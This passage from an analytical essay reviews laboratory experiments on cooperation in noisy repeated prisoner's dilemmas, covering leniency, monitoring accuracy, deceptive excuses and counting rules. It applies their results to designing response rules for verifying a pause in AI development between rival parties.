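The partner was really a computer program. In some rounds a roadblock delayed its delivery by seven seconds. Participants knew that roadblocks could occur, but not whether one had caused a particular delay. Klapwijk and Van Lange measured cooperation as the number of seconds left, out of 25, when the participant delivered the parcel.

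In the first study, 204 people played eight rounds. With a tit-for-tat partner, average cooperation fell from 13.6 seconds without roadblocks to 11.7 with roadblocks in a quarter of the rounds and 9.4 with roadblocks in half. With a partner that always delivered quickly, the figures were 12.8, 13.8 and 10.3, and the effect of noise was not statistically significant. This result was unexpected because people in older experiments without noise had usually exploited unconditional cooperators.

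The second study is closer to the choice in a pause, because its three partners all responded to what the participant did. One was tit-for-tat, one was generous and delivered four seconds faster than the participant just had, and one was stingy and delivered four seconds slower. The 122 participants played nine rounds, with roadblocks in either three rounds or none.

| Partner | Cooperation, no noise | Cooperation, noise | Trust, no noise | Trust, noise |
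|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 15.1 | 13.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 13.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Stingy | 10.3 | 9.6 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

Under noise, trust held up with the generous partner but dropped by a full point on a 7-point scale with tit-for-tat. Noise lowered average cooperation by about as much with the generous partner as with tit-for-tat, but cooperation under noise rose over the nine rounds only with the generous partner.

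It is also doubtful that the generous side gained from its generosity within nine rounds. On these averages, the generous program under noise received 1.35 seconds more cooperation per round than tit-for-tat did, worth about €1.90, but it gave nearly five seconds more, which cost it about €2.85. It would therefore have earned roughly €1 less per round, out of about €25. Cooperation with it was rising, so a longer game might have reversed that difference. In a pause, a government might likewise have to accept some loss at first so that its rival trusts it more later.

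### How far these results apply to a pause

The people in these experiments were volunteers at universities, many of them students, and they played for small sums. In the Harvard sessions, cooperating cost less than seven cents, and players took 1.3 seconds on average to choose. A government would have advisers and weeks to think, and it is hard to know how its choices would differ. But the players responded strongly to the incentives, and a government would too.

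A more serious difference is that no single defection in the experiments could do lasting harm. A lenient player who overlooked one scored 2 points less than by defecting, then carried on from the same position as before. If a rival's secret training run could decide the race, the harm from overlooking an alarm might be far greater than one round's lost payoff. The experiments therefore apply best to a pause in which the response window is much longer than the time between reviews.

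The games run by Fudenberg and colleagues lasted eight rounds on average, so the researchers could hardly tell players who never forgave from players who punished for a long time. Players had many attempts with new partners. When cooperating gave the partner twice what it cost the player (b/c = 2), the share who cooperated in the first round rose over the session, which suggests that some had to learn that cooperating was worthwhile. The parties to an AI pause would probably get only one attempt, and they could not start again with new partners if it collapsed.

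Laboratories and governments also act through leaders who answer to others, and *Coping with noise in social dilemmas* (Reinders Folmer, Wildschut and colleagues, 2017) tested whether that matters. In the experiment, 294 Dutch students played 35 rounds, either for themselves or as the representative of a university team whose rewards depended on the result. Players had ten coins in each round, each worth twice as much to the other side as to themselves, so b/c was 2. The opponent was again a tit-for-tat program. In the noisy version, the computer took three coins from one side's gift every fourth round.

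Without noise, individuals and representatives were equally cooperative after the first round, giving 6.1 and 6.2 coins on average. Noise lowered the individuals' gifts by 5%, to 5.8 coins, and the representatives' by 19%, to 5.0. Reinders Folmer and colleagues attribute the difference to trust. Players who believed that the other side meant well coped better with noise, and representatives were less likely to believe it. The teams existed mainly in the instructions, and representatives had no colleagues to consult or persuade, so real institutions may behave differently. Still, we can't assume that leaders would overlook a first apparent breach as often as the individuals at Harvard did. If they wouldn't, it would be more useful than these experiments imply for the parties to agree on a rule before an alarm puts leaders under pressure from angry colleagues.

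Adding parties makes accidents more frequent. If each party has an error probability of 1/8, the chance that at least one cooperating party appears to defect in a given round is 23% with two parties and 55% with six. A pause among six developers that ended at the first apparent breach would usually end by its second review. The parties could instead punish only the suspect, but they would have to agree on who it was. Van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens (2017) studied that kind of arrangement with noisy public signals in *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* and found that it did not help.

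The Harvard players also knew the exact error rate and that the computer applied it equally to everyone, so they could judge how much benefit of the doubt an opponent deserved. The parties to a pause would have to estimate their false alarm rate, and a rival would have reason to make them overestimate it.

The two-player experiments all used execution errors, in which the harm is real even when nobody intended it. Overlooking an observation error does less damage, because a rival that only appeared to train a model has gained nothing. But an observation error can be harder to recover from, because a developer may not know that it has set off a false alarm. A Harvard player whose move the computer had reversed knew about it and could understand why the other player then defected.

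## Does better information about the rival raise cooperation in experiments?

Most players in the leniency experiments could not control how much noise they faced. Other experiments varied the amount of noise, or what players knew about it, and measured the effect on cooperation. Aoyagi and Fréchette did this with 240 Ohio State University undergraduates, who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each round had a 90% chance of being followed by another.

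### A shared signal with more or less noise

Each player earned 25 points in a round if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 28 and the other 15. Players did not see each other's moves. Both saw the same number, which averaged 20 when both had cooperated, 18 when one had defected and 16 when both had defected. The computer added a random error with a typical size (standard deviation) of 0, 1.4, 5.7 or 14, depending on the session. In a fifth condition, players saw no number, which is equivalent to infinite noise. In a sixth, players saw moves exactly but changed partners after every round, so nobody could reward or punish a partner later.

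This is public monitoring with pure observation errors, because the noise affected what players saw but not their earnings. The number resembles the market price in Green and Porter's cartel model, or a single published figure for both sides' total training activity during a pause.

The results below are shares of the possible gain from cooperation. A pair that always defects gets 0% and a pair that always cooperates gets 100%.

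| Typical error in the signal | Theoretical maximum | What players achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85% |
| 1.4 | 95% | 77% |
| 5.7 | 49% | 70% |
| 14 | 0% | 47% |
| No signal | 0% | 27% |
| No noise, new partner every round | 0% | 42% |

With a fixed partner, players did better at every step from more noise to less, and each difference was statistically significant.

The theoretical maximum is the most that two players can earn in an equilibrium in which both follow the same rule. They can reach it with a form of grim trigger, in which both cooperate until the number falls below a threshold and then defect for good. A high threshold deters defection, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm, in which the number falls below the threshold by bad luck although both players cooperated. With a typical error of 1.4, the best threshold is about 15.6. The chance of falling below it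 in any round is then 0.6% if both players cooperate and 4.5% if one defects. With a typical error of 5.7, the best threshold is about 14.2 and the chances are 12% and 19%, so a false alarm would end cooperation after eight or nine rounds on average.

With a typical error of 14, no threshold deters defection. Deterrence in this game requires the number to be more than 4/3 (about 1.33) times as likely to fall below the threshold after one player defects as after both cooperate. With this much error, it is at most 1.22 times as likely.

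Players earned less than the theoretical maximum at the two lowest noise levels and more than it at the higher ones. Aoyagi and Fréchette think mistakes could explain both results. Mistakes lower earnings when the best plan is to cooperate nearly always, because most of them are accidental defections, and raise earnings when the best plan is to defect, because most are then accidental cooperation. Some players also seem to have cooperated regardless of their incentives, since even those who changed partners every round got 42% of the possible gain.

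Cooperation rose most, by 23 percentage points, when the typical error fell from 14 to 5.7, which is also when cooperation becomes possible in theory. Removing the last small error added only 7 points. If the same holds for an AI pause, better monitoring helps most when the existing evidence is too weak to deter a breach at all.

Players earned about the same in all six conditions in the first game, and these differences appeared by the third. By the last game, 85% of players began by cooperating in the three conditions where cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 41% in the other three. The parties to a pause might not have time to learn how much cooperation their evidence can support.

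In most conditions, the rule that best described the players was to cooperate if the latest number was above some threshold and otherwise to defect, without waiting for a second bad number. But a player can also be lenient by lowering the threshold, and *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) points out that players did this as the noise grew. In an AI pause, the equivalent would be to act only on strong evidence, however often weak evidence turns up.

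### Fewer accidents

The Harvard experiment on leniency also included sessions with a lower error rate. At a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 4, Fudenberg and colleagues compared their usual error rate of 1/8 with 1/16 and with no errors at all:

| Error rate | Cooperation, first round | Cooperation, all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 76% | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 1/16 | 87% | 82% | 77% | 47% |
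| 0 | 83% | 78% | 42% | 19% |

Halving the error rate raised overall cooperation by 23 percentage points. Removing the remaining errors made no measurable difference, as the gap between 82% and 78% could easily be due to chance.

Part of the improvement comes simply from having fewer accidental defections. If two players gave up for good at the first defection, halving the error rate from 1/8 to 1/16 would raise the chance of their cooperation lasting eight rounds from 12% to 36%. Many accidents would remain, and players coped with them by being lenient, which means overlooking a first defection. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate that 82% of players used lenient rules at an error rate of 1/16, compared with 40% when there were no errors. So at that error rate, lenient players could cooperate as much as players who never faced an accident.

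Fudenberg and colleagues were surprised that players were more lenient at an error rate of 1/16 than at 1/8, and they left open why this happened. One possible reason is that only about 5% of players always defected at 1/16, compared with 23% at 1/8. A defection by someone who had cooperated before was therefore more likely to be an accident and safer to overlook.

These were execution errors, so halving them removed real harm as well as confusion. A party to a pause could similarly reduce its own errors through internal controls, such as blocking a junior team from starting a large training run without two senior signatures.

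### Showing players what the other meant to do

Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, came closest to testing the two remedies against each other. They kept the Harvard game, in which the computer reversed one move in eight, but told each player what the other had meant to do as well as what the other had actually done. Accidents were as frequent and as costly as before, and only the players' knowledge of them changed. In all, 84 people played with this extra information, at b/c = 1.5 or 4. The table compares their cooperation over all rounds with that of players who saw only actual moves and players who faced no errors:

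| Condition | b/c = 1.5 | b/c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, intentions hidden | 32% | 59% |
| Errors, intentions shown | 60% | 75% |
| No errors | 49% | 78% |

Showing intentions raised cooperation by 28 points at the lower ratio and 16 at the higher one. At both ratios, cooperation was then statistically indistinguishable from its level without errors.

Players mostly ignored accidents once they could recognise them. When the other player's intended and actual moves differed, 82% of responses matched the intended move. This suggests that a rival might overlook the junior team's weekend run if it could see that nobody in charge had ordered it.

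Players also used simpler rules when they knew each other's intentions. With intentions hidden, 43% of the cooperative rules at each ratio looked back no further than the previous round. With intentions shown, the share was 74% at b/c = 1.5 and 81% at b/c = 4. The lenient share of cooperative rules also fell at b/c = 4, from 81% to 59%. Some of the leniency in the earlier sessions therefore probably arose because players could not tell whether the other player had meant the first defection, so they waited for a second.

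At b/c = 1.5, leniency did not fall when intentions were shown. Lenient rules made up 38% of cooperative rules, compared with 31% when intentions were hidden. Rand and colleagues point out that players who could see intentions had less need for leniency, but that leniency was also less risky because most of the people they met were cooperating.

Leniency persisted at b/c = 4. Players who knew that a first defection was intentional still cooperated after it in 55% of cases.

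To see why information helped more at the lower ratio, compare what a player gains by defecting once with what it can expect to lose later. The gain is 1.5 points at both ratios: cooperating costs 2 points, but the computer reverses some moves, so a decision to defect saves only three-quarters of that on average. The expected loss depends on the rule that both players follow. For a player with a clean record, it works out as follows:

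| Rule | Expected loss, b/c = 1.5 | Expected loss, b/c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient grim (two rounds), intentions hidden | 0.5 points | 2.8 points |
| Grim trigger, intentions hidden | 1.3 points | 7.8 points |
| Grim trigger that responds only to intentions | 5.3 points | 31.5 points |

When intentions are hidden and the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) is 1.5, neither grim trigger nor lenient grim deters a defection that gains 1.5. Grim trigger comes close, but accidents leave a defector with little to lose. Lenient grim does worse because it leaves a first defection unpunished. No other rule can sustain cooperation at that ratio either.

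When both players respond only to intentions, every deliberate defection ends cooperation but accidents do not, so the expected loss from defecting is four times as large as under the ordinary grim trigger. At b/c = 4, all three rules already deter defection, so players had less to gain from extra information.

Showing intentions also changed which rules did well at b/c = 1.5. Always defecting was the best rule when intentions were hidden. When they were shown, it earned 4.1 points per interaction, while a version of tit-for-tat that copies the other player's last intention earned 5.5. An estimated 18% of players still always defected.

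At b/c = 1.5, about 15% of players used a rule that punished defections they knew to be accidental as if they were deliberate. Rand and colleagues suggest that these players may have disliked earning less than their partner, or may have feared that the partner would expect retaliation and defect first. The same fear could easily arise in a pause, because A may believe B's account of an unauthorised run and still doubt that B expects to be believed.

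The experiment tested information under ideal conditions. The computer reported intentions truthfully and everyone knew this, whereas a government would have to infer a rival's intentions from evidence that the rival might fake. Rand and colleagues also took the hidden-intentions results from sessions held some years earlier, so they did not randomly assign people to see intentions or not. Because players chose how lenient to be, the results measure what information adds to the leniency that people show anyway, not how much cooperation there would have been at b/c = 4 if everyone had been strict.

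### One report for both sides, or one each

Rivals can also improve their evidence by sharing it. Aoyagi and colleagues studied this with 206 people at New York University. Average payoffs were the same in every session, with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3.8, and each round had a 90% chance of being followed by another. One group saw each other's moves exactly. In the other two groups, every move produced a signal that was wrong 10% of the time. Under private monitoring, players saw only the signal about the other player's move. Under public monitoring, they also saw the signal the other player received about their own move, so they knew when they had set off a false alarm.

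These figures come from the last four games of each session:

| | Perfect monitoring | Public monitoring | Private monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation, all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Players using lenient rules | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| Players using forgiving rules | 46% | 53% | 45% |

Over all rounds, players cooperated 12 percentage points more when they saw noisy public signals of each other's moves than when they saw the moves exactly, a statistically significant difference. One explanation is that players who see the exact move know that a defection was deliberate and have less reason to excuse it. After cooperating themselves and seeing the other player defect, these players cooperated only 41% of the time, compared with 55% after a bad signal among players who saw noisy public signals.

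These results suggest that when both sides can gain a lot from cooperating, an error rate of about 10% in a shared signal does not necessarily do much harm. The evidence is too weak to conclude that a little noise is good for a pause. The 46% under perfect monitoring looks low beside the 78% at Harvard, where players faced no errors and almost the same benefit-to-cost ratio. In earlier experiments, Aoyagi and Fréchette found that payoffs fell as soon as they added a little noise, while Fudenberg and colleagues found slightly more cooperation with a small error rate than with none.

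In theory, cooperation under private monitoring is much harder to sustain than these results suggest. Suppose A is sure that B will cooperate. Then a bad signal about B must be an error, and A should ignore it. But if A ignores every bad signal, B can defect without risk. Any equilibrium with some cooperation therefore requires players to randomise in carefully chosen proportions. Participants with private signals are unlikely to have worked these out, yet they cooperated as much as those who saw everything. Over all rounds, they cooperated 12 points less than those with public signals. That difference was not statistically significant, although the difference in the first round was.

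Under private monitoring, the most common cooperative rule was a running tally. The player starts at zero, adds one for each good signal and subtracts one for each bad signal, keeping the tally between −2 and 2, and cooperates unless the tally is negative. About 20% of players seem to have used this rule, compared with none under perfect monitoring. At the start, one bad signal makes the player defect, but after two good signals it takes three bad ones in a row. A party to a pause could follow the same rule without knowing what its rival has seen.

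Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that cooperation is harder to sustain with private information than these results imply. Aoyagi and colleagues cite research on cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins, whose members went to great lengths to tell one another their sales. They would hardly have gone to that trouble and run the legal risk if each firm's private impressions had been enough to sustain cooperation.

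A false alarm can also do less damage if players later learn that it was false. Aoyagi and Fréchette describe an experiment by Feinberg and Snyder, who occasionally falsified the payoffs shown to players. Players colluded less when the researchers kept the falsifications secret than when they revealed them afterwards. An inspection that clears a suspected party a month after an alarm might therefore help to repair a pause, although a laboratory player can be surer of the correction than a government could.

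The errors in the New York signals were independent of each other, so an error in one signal gave players no clue about whether the other was wrong. In a pause, both sides might set off false alarms at the same time, for example if a surge in demand for AI services made data centres in both countries unusually busy. Each side would know that its own activity was innocent and could guess that the other's might be too.

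### How accuracy changes retaliation

Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2016), in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, varied the quality of private signals. Their 108 players, students recruited by the University of Tokyo, each played three games with signals that were right 90% of the time and three with signals that were right 60% of the time. A player who cooperated gave up 10 points and the other player gained 55, and each round had a 29 in 30 chance of being followed by another. Under those conditions, cooperation could be an equilibrium even with the poorer signals. In 2018 the researchers ran sessions with 112 other people, each of whom played at only one accuracy level, 90% or 70%.

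| Signal accuracy | Cooperation, all rounds | After a good signal | After a bad signal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 85% | 34% | 51 points |
| 60% | 36% | 44% | 27% | 17 points |
| 90% (2018) | 85% | 93% | 55% | 37 points |
| 70% (2018) | 59% | 72% | 42% | 30 points |

Cooperation was much higher with better signals both times. In the first set of sessions, the gap widened with experience. From the first game to the third, cooperation rose by about 10 points with the accurate signals and fell by about 12 with the poor ones.

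The last column measures retaliation, or how much less often players cooperated after a bad signal than after a good one. Call it R, and let p be the accuracy of the signal. A player who defects makes a bad signal more likely by 2p − 1, so its expected loss in the next round is

(29/30) × (2p − 1) × R × 55 points

To offset the 10 points a player saves by defecting, R must be about 24% when signals are 90% accurate, 47% when they are 70% accurate and 94% when they are 60% accurate. Players should therefore retaliate after almost every bad signal if their signals are poor, but can let most bad signals go unpunished if their signals are accurate.

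People did the opposite in the first experiment, retaliating three times as strongly when signals were accurate. By the formula above, defecting lowered a player's expected score in the next round by about 22 points at 90% accuracy and by less than 2 points at 60%. In the 2018 sessions, retaliation was about as strong at both levels of accuracy, with no statistically significant difference, and the expected loss was 16 points at 90% and 6 at 70%. So defecting left a player better off only when signals were poor.

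Poor evidence therefore weakened deterrence in two ways. It made defections harder to distinguish from errors, and players who doubted the evidence were no more willing to act on it, although only a much stronger response would have deterred defection. A government with weak evidence of a breach might understandably hesitate for the same reason. Its rival would then have little to fear from breaching the pause, even though nobody had chosen a lenient policy.

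Leniency did not make up for the poor signals either. The researchers estimated that 65% of players used uncooperative rules when signals were 60% accurate, compared with 16% when they were 90% accurate. The estimated share using lenient rules, which wait for several bad signals before retaliating, was 4% with the poor signals and 21% with the accurate ones.

Most players instead fitted generous tit-for-tat, a rule under which a player may respond to any bad signal, but only some of the time. Kayaba and colleagues think that this describes their players better than a habit of waiting for a second or third bad signal. Fudenberg and colleagues tested for such random responses at Harvard and found that most players there did wait. The difference matters for a pause because a rival knows that its first alarm will bring no response under a waiting rule, but can never be sure of that when responses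 are random.

### What accuracy might be worth

In all five experiments, the researchers set the accuracy of the information and gave it to players for free. The parties to a pause would have to choose between buying a better signal and being more lenient with a poor one, but the players did not.

The results of Rand and colleagues suggest roughly how much players should have been willing to pay to see intentions. With intentions shown, each player would have earned about 0.7 points more per round at b/c = 4, and about 0.2 points more at b/c = 1.5. The information raised cooperation more at b/c = 1.5, but each extra act of cooperation was worth much less, so the information was worth over three times as much at b/c = 4. At b/c = 1.5, a fee of a tenth of the cost of cooperating would have used up nearly the whole gain.

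## What can a rival gain by exploiting leniency?

A player who retaliates only after two defections in a row leaves a single defection unpunished. This does little harm when most defections are accidents, but a rival that knows the rule can defect on purpose, cooperate for a round and then defect again.

### How alternating beats tit-for-two-tats

Suppose A uses tit-for-two-tats and B alternates, defecting in odd rounds and cooperating in even ones. Without accidents, B never defects twice in a row, so A cooperates in every round. At a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 4 in the Harvard game, B gets 8 points when it defects and 6 when it cooperates, an average of 7. A gets −2 and 6 in those rounds, an average of 2. If both had always cooperated, each would have averaged 6.

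Accidents make alternating riskier, because the computer may turn B's intended cooperation into a defection right next to a deliberate one. Any two consecutive moves by B include one intended defection and one intended cooperation, so both come out as defections with probability 7/8 × 1/8, or about 11%. For a player who always intends to cooperate, the probability is 1.6%. At b/c = 4, alternating saves B 6.4 points over an average interaction and loses it 3.4 points because A cooperates less, so B still gains about 3 points.

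These are the expected points per interaction, including accidents:

| b/c | Each player, if both use tit-for-two-tats | B, if it alternates | A, if B alternates | B, if it also watches its own accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.9 | 11.9 | −1.6 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 13.8 | 18.4 | 2.2 | 19.2 |
| 2.5 | 20.7 | 24.9 | 6.0 | 25.9 |
| 4 | 41.4 | 44.4 | 17.4 | 46.0 |

The last column describes a refinement in which B defects only if its previous move came out as cooperation, which makes two defections in a row less likely. B can do this because it knows when the computer has reversed its move.

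Alternating earns more against tit-for-two-tats than playing tit-for-two-tats does, so two players who both use tit-for-two-tats are not in equilibrium at any of the four ratios, as Fudenberg and colleagues point out. The punishment is too small and too unlikely to deter defection. At b/c = 4, one deliberate defection from a clean record gains 1.5 points on average. It raises the chance of a punishment two rounds later by 9.4 percentage points, and a punishment takes 6 points from the defector. Allowing for the chance that the game ends first, the expected loss is about 0.4 points.

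The rule fails even at a much higher b/c. Raising b/c far enough would make a first defection unprofitable, but A would then also do better to cooperate in the rounds where the rule requires it to punish.

Lenient grim is harder to exploit because it never forgives. Against the version that waits for two rounds, Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that a single defection from a clean record gains 0.6 points at b/c = 2 and 0.1 at 2.5, but loses 1.3 at 4. Never forgiving also lowers honest players' scores, because accidents sometimes end their cooperation for good. At b/c = 4, two players using lenient grim earn 34.1 points each, compared with 41.4 for two using tit-for-two-tats.

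### Why exploitation earned so little at Harvard

The Harvard players used many different rules, so Fudenberg and colleagues simulated what three exploitative rules would have earned against that mix. Each exploitative rule opens with a defection and then follows an ordinary cooperative rule. The paper gives no figure for alternating, but its estimates of the share of players using each rule imply roughly the values in the last row.

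| Rule | b/c = 1.5 | b/c = 2 | b/c = 2.5 | b/c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule that people used | 3.73 | 9.03 | 14.72 | 29.67 |
| Defect once, then tit-for-tat | 2.89 | 9.19 | 14.66 | 28.76 |
| Defect once, then tit-for-two-tats | 1.93 | 9.14 | 14.87 | 29.73 |
| Defect once, then lenient grim (three rounds) | 2.34 | 9.54 | 14.83 | 28.92 |
| Alternate | 1.3 | 8.5 | 14.3 | 28.6 |

The best cooperative rule in use earned 5.3% less than the best exploitative one at b/c = 2, 0.9% less at 2.5 and 0.2% less at 4. The difference was less than two cents per interaction at b/c = 2 and about a fifth of a cent at 4. Fudenberg and colleagues think this small margin may be one reason nobody used the exploitative rules.

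Alternating beats tit-for-two-tats head to head, but at the three higher ratios it would have earned 3 to 6% less than the best rule in use. It does badly against grim trigger and tit-for-tat, and it wastes cooperation on people who always defect. An exploiter that couldn't tell which kind of partner it had would have done better to cooperate.

Many players were also far from the best response to the people around them. The 14 to 29% who always defected, even at the ratios where this greatly reduced their payoffs, had not worked out how to profit from lenient partners.

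A rival in an AI pause, by contrast, would face the same opponent for years, could study how that opponent had handled earlier alarms, and might know the response rule because the two sides had negotiated it. It could also pay people to simulate thousands of ways to breach. Against a known tit-for-two-tats, alternating between breaching and complying earns 7% more than always complying at b/c = 4 and 33% more at b/c = 2. We therefore can't infer much about what such a rival could gain from the margins of 0.2 to 5.3%.

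It is less clear how much more people would learn to exploit each other with longer experience. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. The typical first defection came earlier and earlier for about a week, then stopped shifting. About 40% of the players were what the researchers call resilient cooperators. Such people can keep cooperation worthwhile for others in a large group, but each party to a two-party pause faces only one rival, which may not behave this way.

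### Passing off a defection as an accident

Some of the Harvard players did exploit noise. In written comments that Fudenberg and colleagues reproduced, at least six described defecting in the hope that their partner would blame the computer. One cooperated for two or three rounds first, so that a defection would look unintentional. Another, playing with an error rate of 1/16, defected about every fourth time and then went back to cooperating. The estimates could easily miss this behavior because none of the 20 rules that the researchers tested behaves like this.

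In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) measured such deception directly. They ran the same game with 312 people in Nottingham, and the computer again reversed one move in eight. In half of the sessions, players had to send a message with every move saying which option they had chosen. Messages were free and nobody checked them, so a player could defect and claim that the computer had reversed the move.

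| | b/c = 1.5 | b/c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate defections passed off as accidents | 40% | 39% |
| The same, for a player's first defection in a game | 51% | 55% |
| Claimed accidents that really were accidents | 8% | 24% |
| Partner cooperated after a claimed accident, if the previous round was clean | 31% | 52% |
| Partner cooperated after an admitted defection, if the previous round was clean | 14% | 29% |
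| Partner cooperated after two claimed accidents in a row | 7% | 16% |

When the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 2, players cooperated 52% of the time after a partner with a clean previous round claimed an accident, although three-quarters of all claimed accidents were lies. They cooperated much less often after a second excuse in a row. Nearly everyone lied at least once (98% of players at the lower ratio and 92% at the higher), but most lied in no more than 30% of rounds.

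Players still cooperated when they could lie in their messages. When the benefit of cooperating was twice the cost, intended cooperation was 44% with messages and 33% without. When the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, it was 21% with messages and 25% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Arechar and colleagues suggest that a claim to have meant well is believable only when the speaker has a selfish reason to cooperate. If so, explanations after an alarm would help most in a pause that both sides already want to keep.

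Hiding did more damage in experiments that let people choose how much others could see. In *Endogenous Reputation Formation under the Shadow of the Future*, Kamei let players conceal their identity from changing partners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When concealment was free, enough players hid their identity that cooperation failed. When they had to pay to hide it, almost everyone disclosed it. In a separate experiment by Kamei, many players declined to reveal their past behaviour, and cooperation again failed to develop. A party to a pause might likewise refuse inspections if it could do so without penalty.

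Experiments with laboratory markets give similar results. Davis and Holt (1998), in *Conspiracies and Secret Discounts in Laboratory Markets*, found that sellers who could see each other's prices almost always agreed on near-monopoly prices and kept to them. When sellers could offer individual buyers secret discounts, the agreements were much harder to sustain and prices tended to fall towards competitive levels. *Conspiracies and secret price discounts in the marketplace* (2005) reports a milder effect from a field experiment, in which sellers with imperfect signals of each other's prices ended up between competition and full collusion.

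### Small repeated breaches and one decisive breach

An overlooked defection in the Harvard experiment did no lasting harm. But if B secretly trained AI for one quarter, it would gain a better model and knowledge that A lacks, and it would keep both after returning to the pause. With leads as short as Amodei describes, even one or two quarters of secret training could matter.

The danger of an exploit therefore depends on how many quarters of secret training it would take to settle the race. If it would take many, the main danger is a series of breaches that are each too small to provoke a response but can add up to a decisive lead. For example, if the evidence is perfect but the rule waits for two alarms in a row, B could train every other quarter and gain four quarters of training in two years without any response.

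If a single breach would settle the race, B doesn't need a clever pattern of breaches. In the deterrence condition, the gain g is then very large, and the loss L is small because A can do little in response by then. Even a strict rule protects A only if an alarm comes while there is still time to act, and waiting for further alarms uses up some of that time.

| Rule | Small repeated breaches | One decisive breach |
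|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Each breach that A detects brings a response | Can succeed before the first alarm |
| Tit-for-two-tats | B can alternate | Can succeed before two alarms in a row |
| Lenient grim | B can alternate, but risks ending the pause for good | Can succeed before the required run of alarms |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Every breach carries some risk | Can succeed if A happens to ignore the first alarm |
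| Cumulative count | B gets a limited number of free breaches | Can succeed before the count reaches its limit |

Generous tit-for-tat, which ignores some defections at random, offers B no safe moment to defect. If A punishes a defection with probability r, then in the Harvard game no pattern of defection pays as long as

r ≥ 1 / (0.656 × b/c)

where 0.656 is 7/8, the chance of another round, times 3/4, the effect of a player's choice on the actual move. At b/c = 4, A needs to punish only 38% of defections. The figure is 61% at 2.5 and 76% at 2, while at 1.5 even certain punishment isn't enough. A party can therefore be lenient without being predictable. However, a government might find it hard to explain to its own public, or to its rival, that it had responded to one alarm and ignored a similar one by lot.

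### Counting alarms over a longer period

A party that wants a predictable rule can remember more than the last two reviews. One Harvard player reported doing something like this, switching to defection when a partner had defected in more than one round in eight.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity*, studied a rule based on such a count. The player subtracts its own past defections from the other player's and cooperates as long as the difference is no greater than a fixed tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 and no accidents, the alternating player fares like this:

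| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating player | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Cumulative count | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |

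After the third defection the difference is 3, so the counting player defects in round 6, which brings the difference back to 2. From then on it answers every defection with one of its own. At b/c = 4, the alternating player earns 40 points in the eight rounds, compared with 56 against tit-for-two-tats and 48 for steady cooperation. The alternating player would do better to defect twice and then always cooperate, which would earn 4 points more than steady cooperation.

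Li and colleagues proved that in a very long game, a counting player and any opponent end up with the same average payoff. By their formula, when accidents reverse one move in eight, two counting players with a tolerance of 2 cooperate in 85% of rounds, close to the maximum of 87.5% that accidents allow. Two tit-for-tat players would cooperate in only 50% of rounds in the long run.

An equal average payoff is less reassuring when leads persist, because B's unanswered breaches could decide the race. If A answers each quarter of secret training by B with a quarter of its own, the two stay level but both end up with more dangerous models.

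It is unclear how naturally people would follow such a rule. In an experiment, Li and colleagues found that it predicted behaviour better than several classical rules. But Fudenberg and colleagues tested nine rules that stop cooperating for good once the partner's share of defections passes a threshold, and found no clear sign that people used any of them. Newer simulations have produced alternatives. A player in *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025) also keeps a running count, but resets it to zero and retaliates as soon as the other player exploits it. This would stop the alternating player at once, but it would also punish a first apparent breach. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), a player that infers the other's thinking did better than fixed rules and maintained cooperation under a wider range of noise.

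Li and colleagues assume that both players see what actually happened. When the evidence is noisy, false alarms accumulate even if B is innocent. With a false alarm rate of 1/8 and quarterly reviews, an innocent B would set off its third alarm after six years on average. If alarms never expired, they would eventually end any pause, so old ones have to drop out of the count.

Suppose, then, that A responds to three alarms in any eight reviews. With the false alarm rate of 1/8 and detection rate of 7/8 from the earlier quarterly example, these are the chances of a response within two years:

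| What B does | First alarm | Two in a row | Three in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies throughout | 66% | 10% | 7% |
| Breaches in one quarter, midway | 95% | 24% | 19% |
| Breaches every other quarter | over 99% | 40% | 95% |
| Breaches throughout | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The count catches an alternating rival more than twice as often as the two-in-a-row rule does, and it punishes an innocent rival slightly less often. It takes longer to respond to a continuous breach, 3.4 reviews on average instead of 2.4. A could avoid most of that delay by responding to two alarms in a row or three in eight, whichever came first. The chance of a response within two years would then be 12% for an innocent rival and 95% for an alternating one.

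A rival that knew about the count would breach less often. If it trained secretly in two quarters out of eight, the count would catch it 46% of the time. The count also depends on good evidence. With a detection rate of 1/2, the chance of catching an alternating rival falls from 95% to 49%. Against a rival that needs only one secret quarter, the count does no better than waiting for two alarms in a row.

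## What does it cost to act on monitoring that stays unreliable?

A party that fears missing breaches has reason to spend more on monitoring, but that spending can fail. Leaders may treat the evidence as firm when it is still noisy, a cheater may switch to something nobody measures, and inspectors may learn secrets that put the inspected side at risk.

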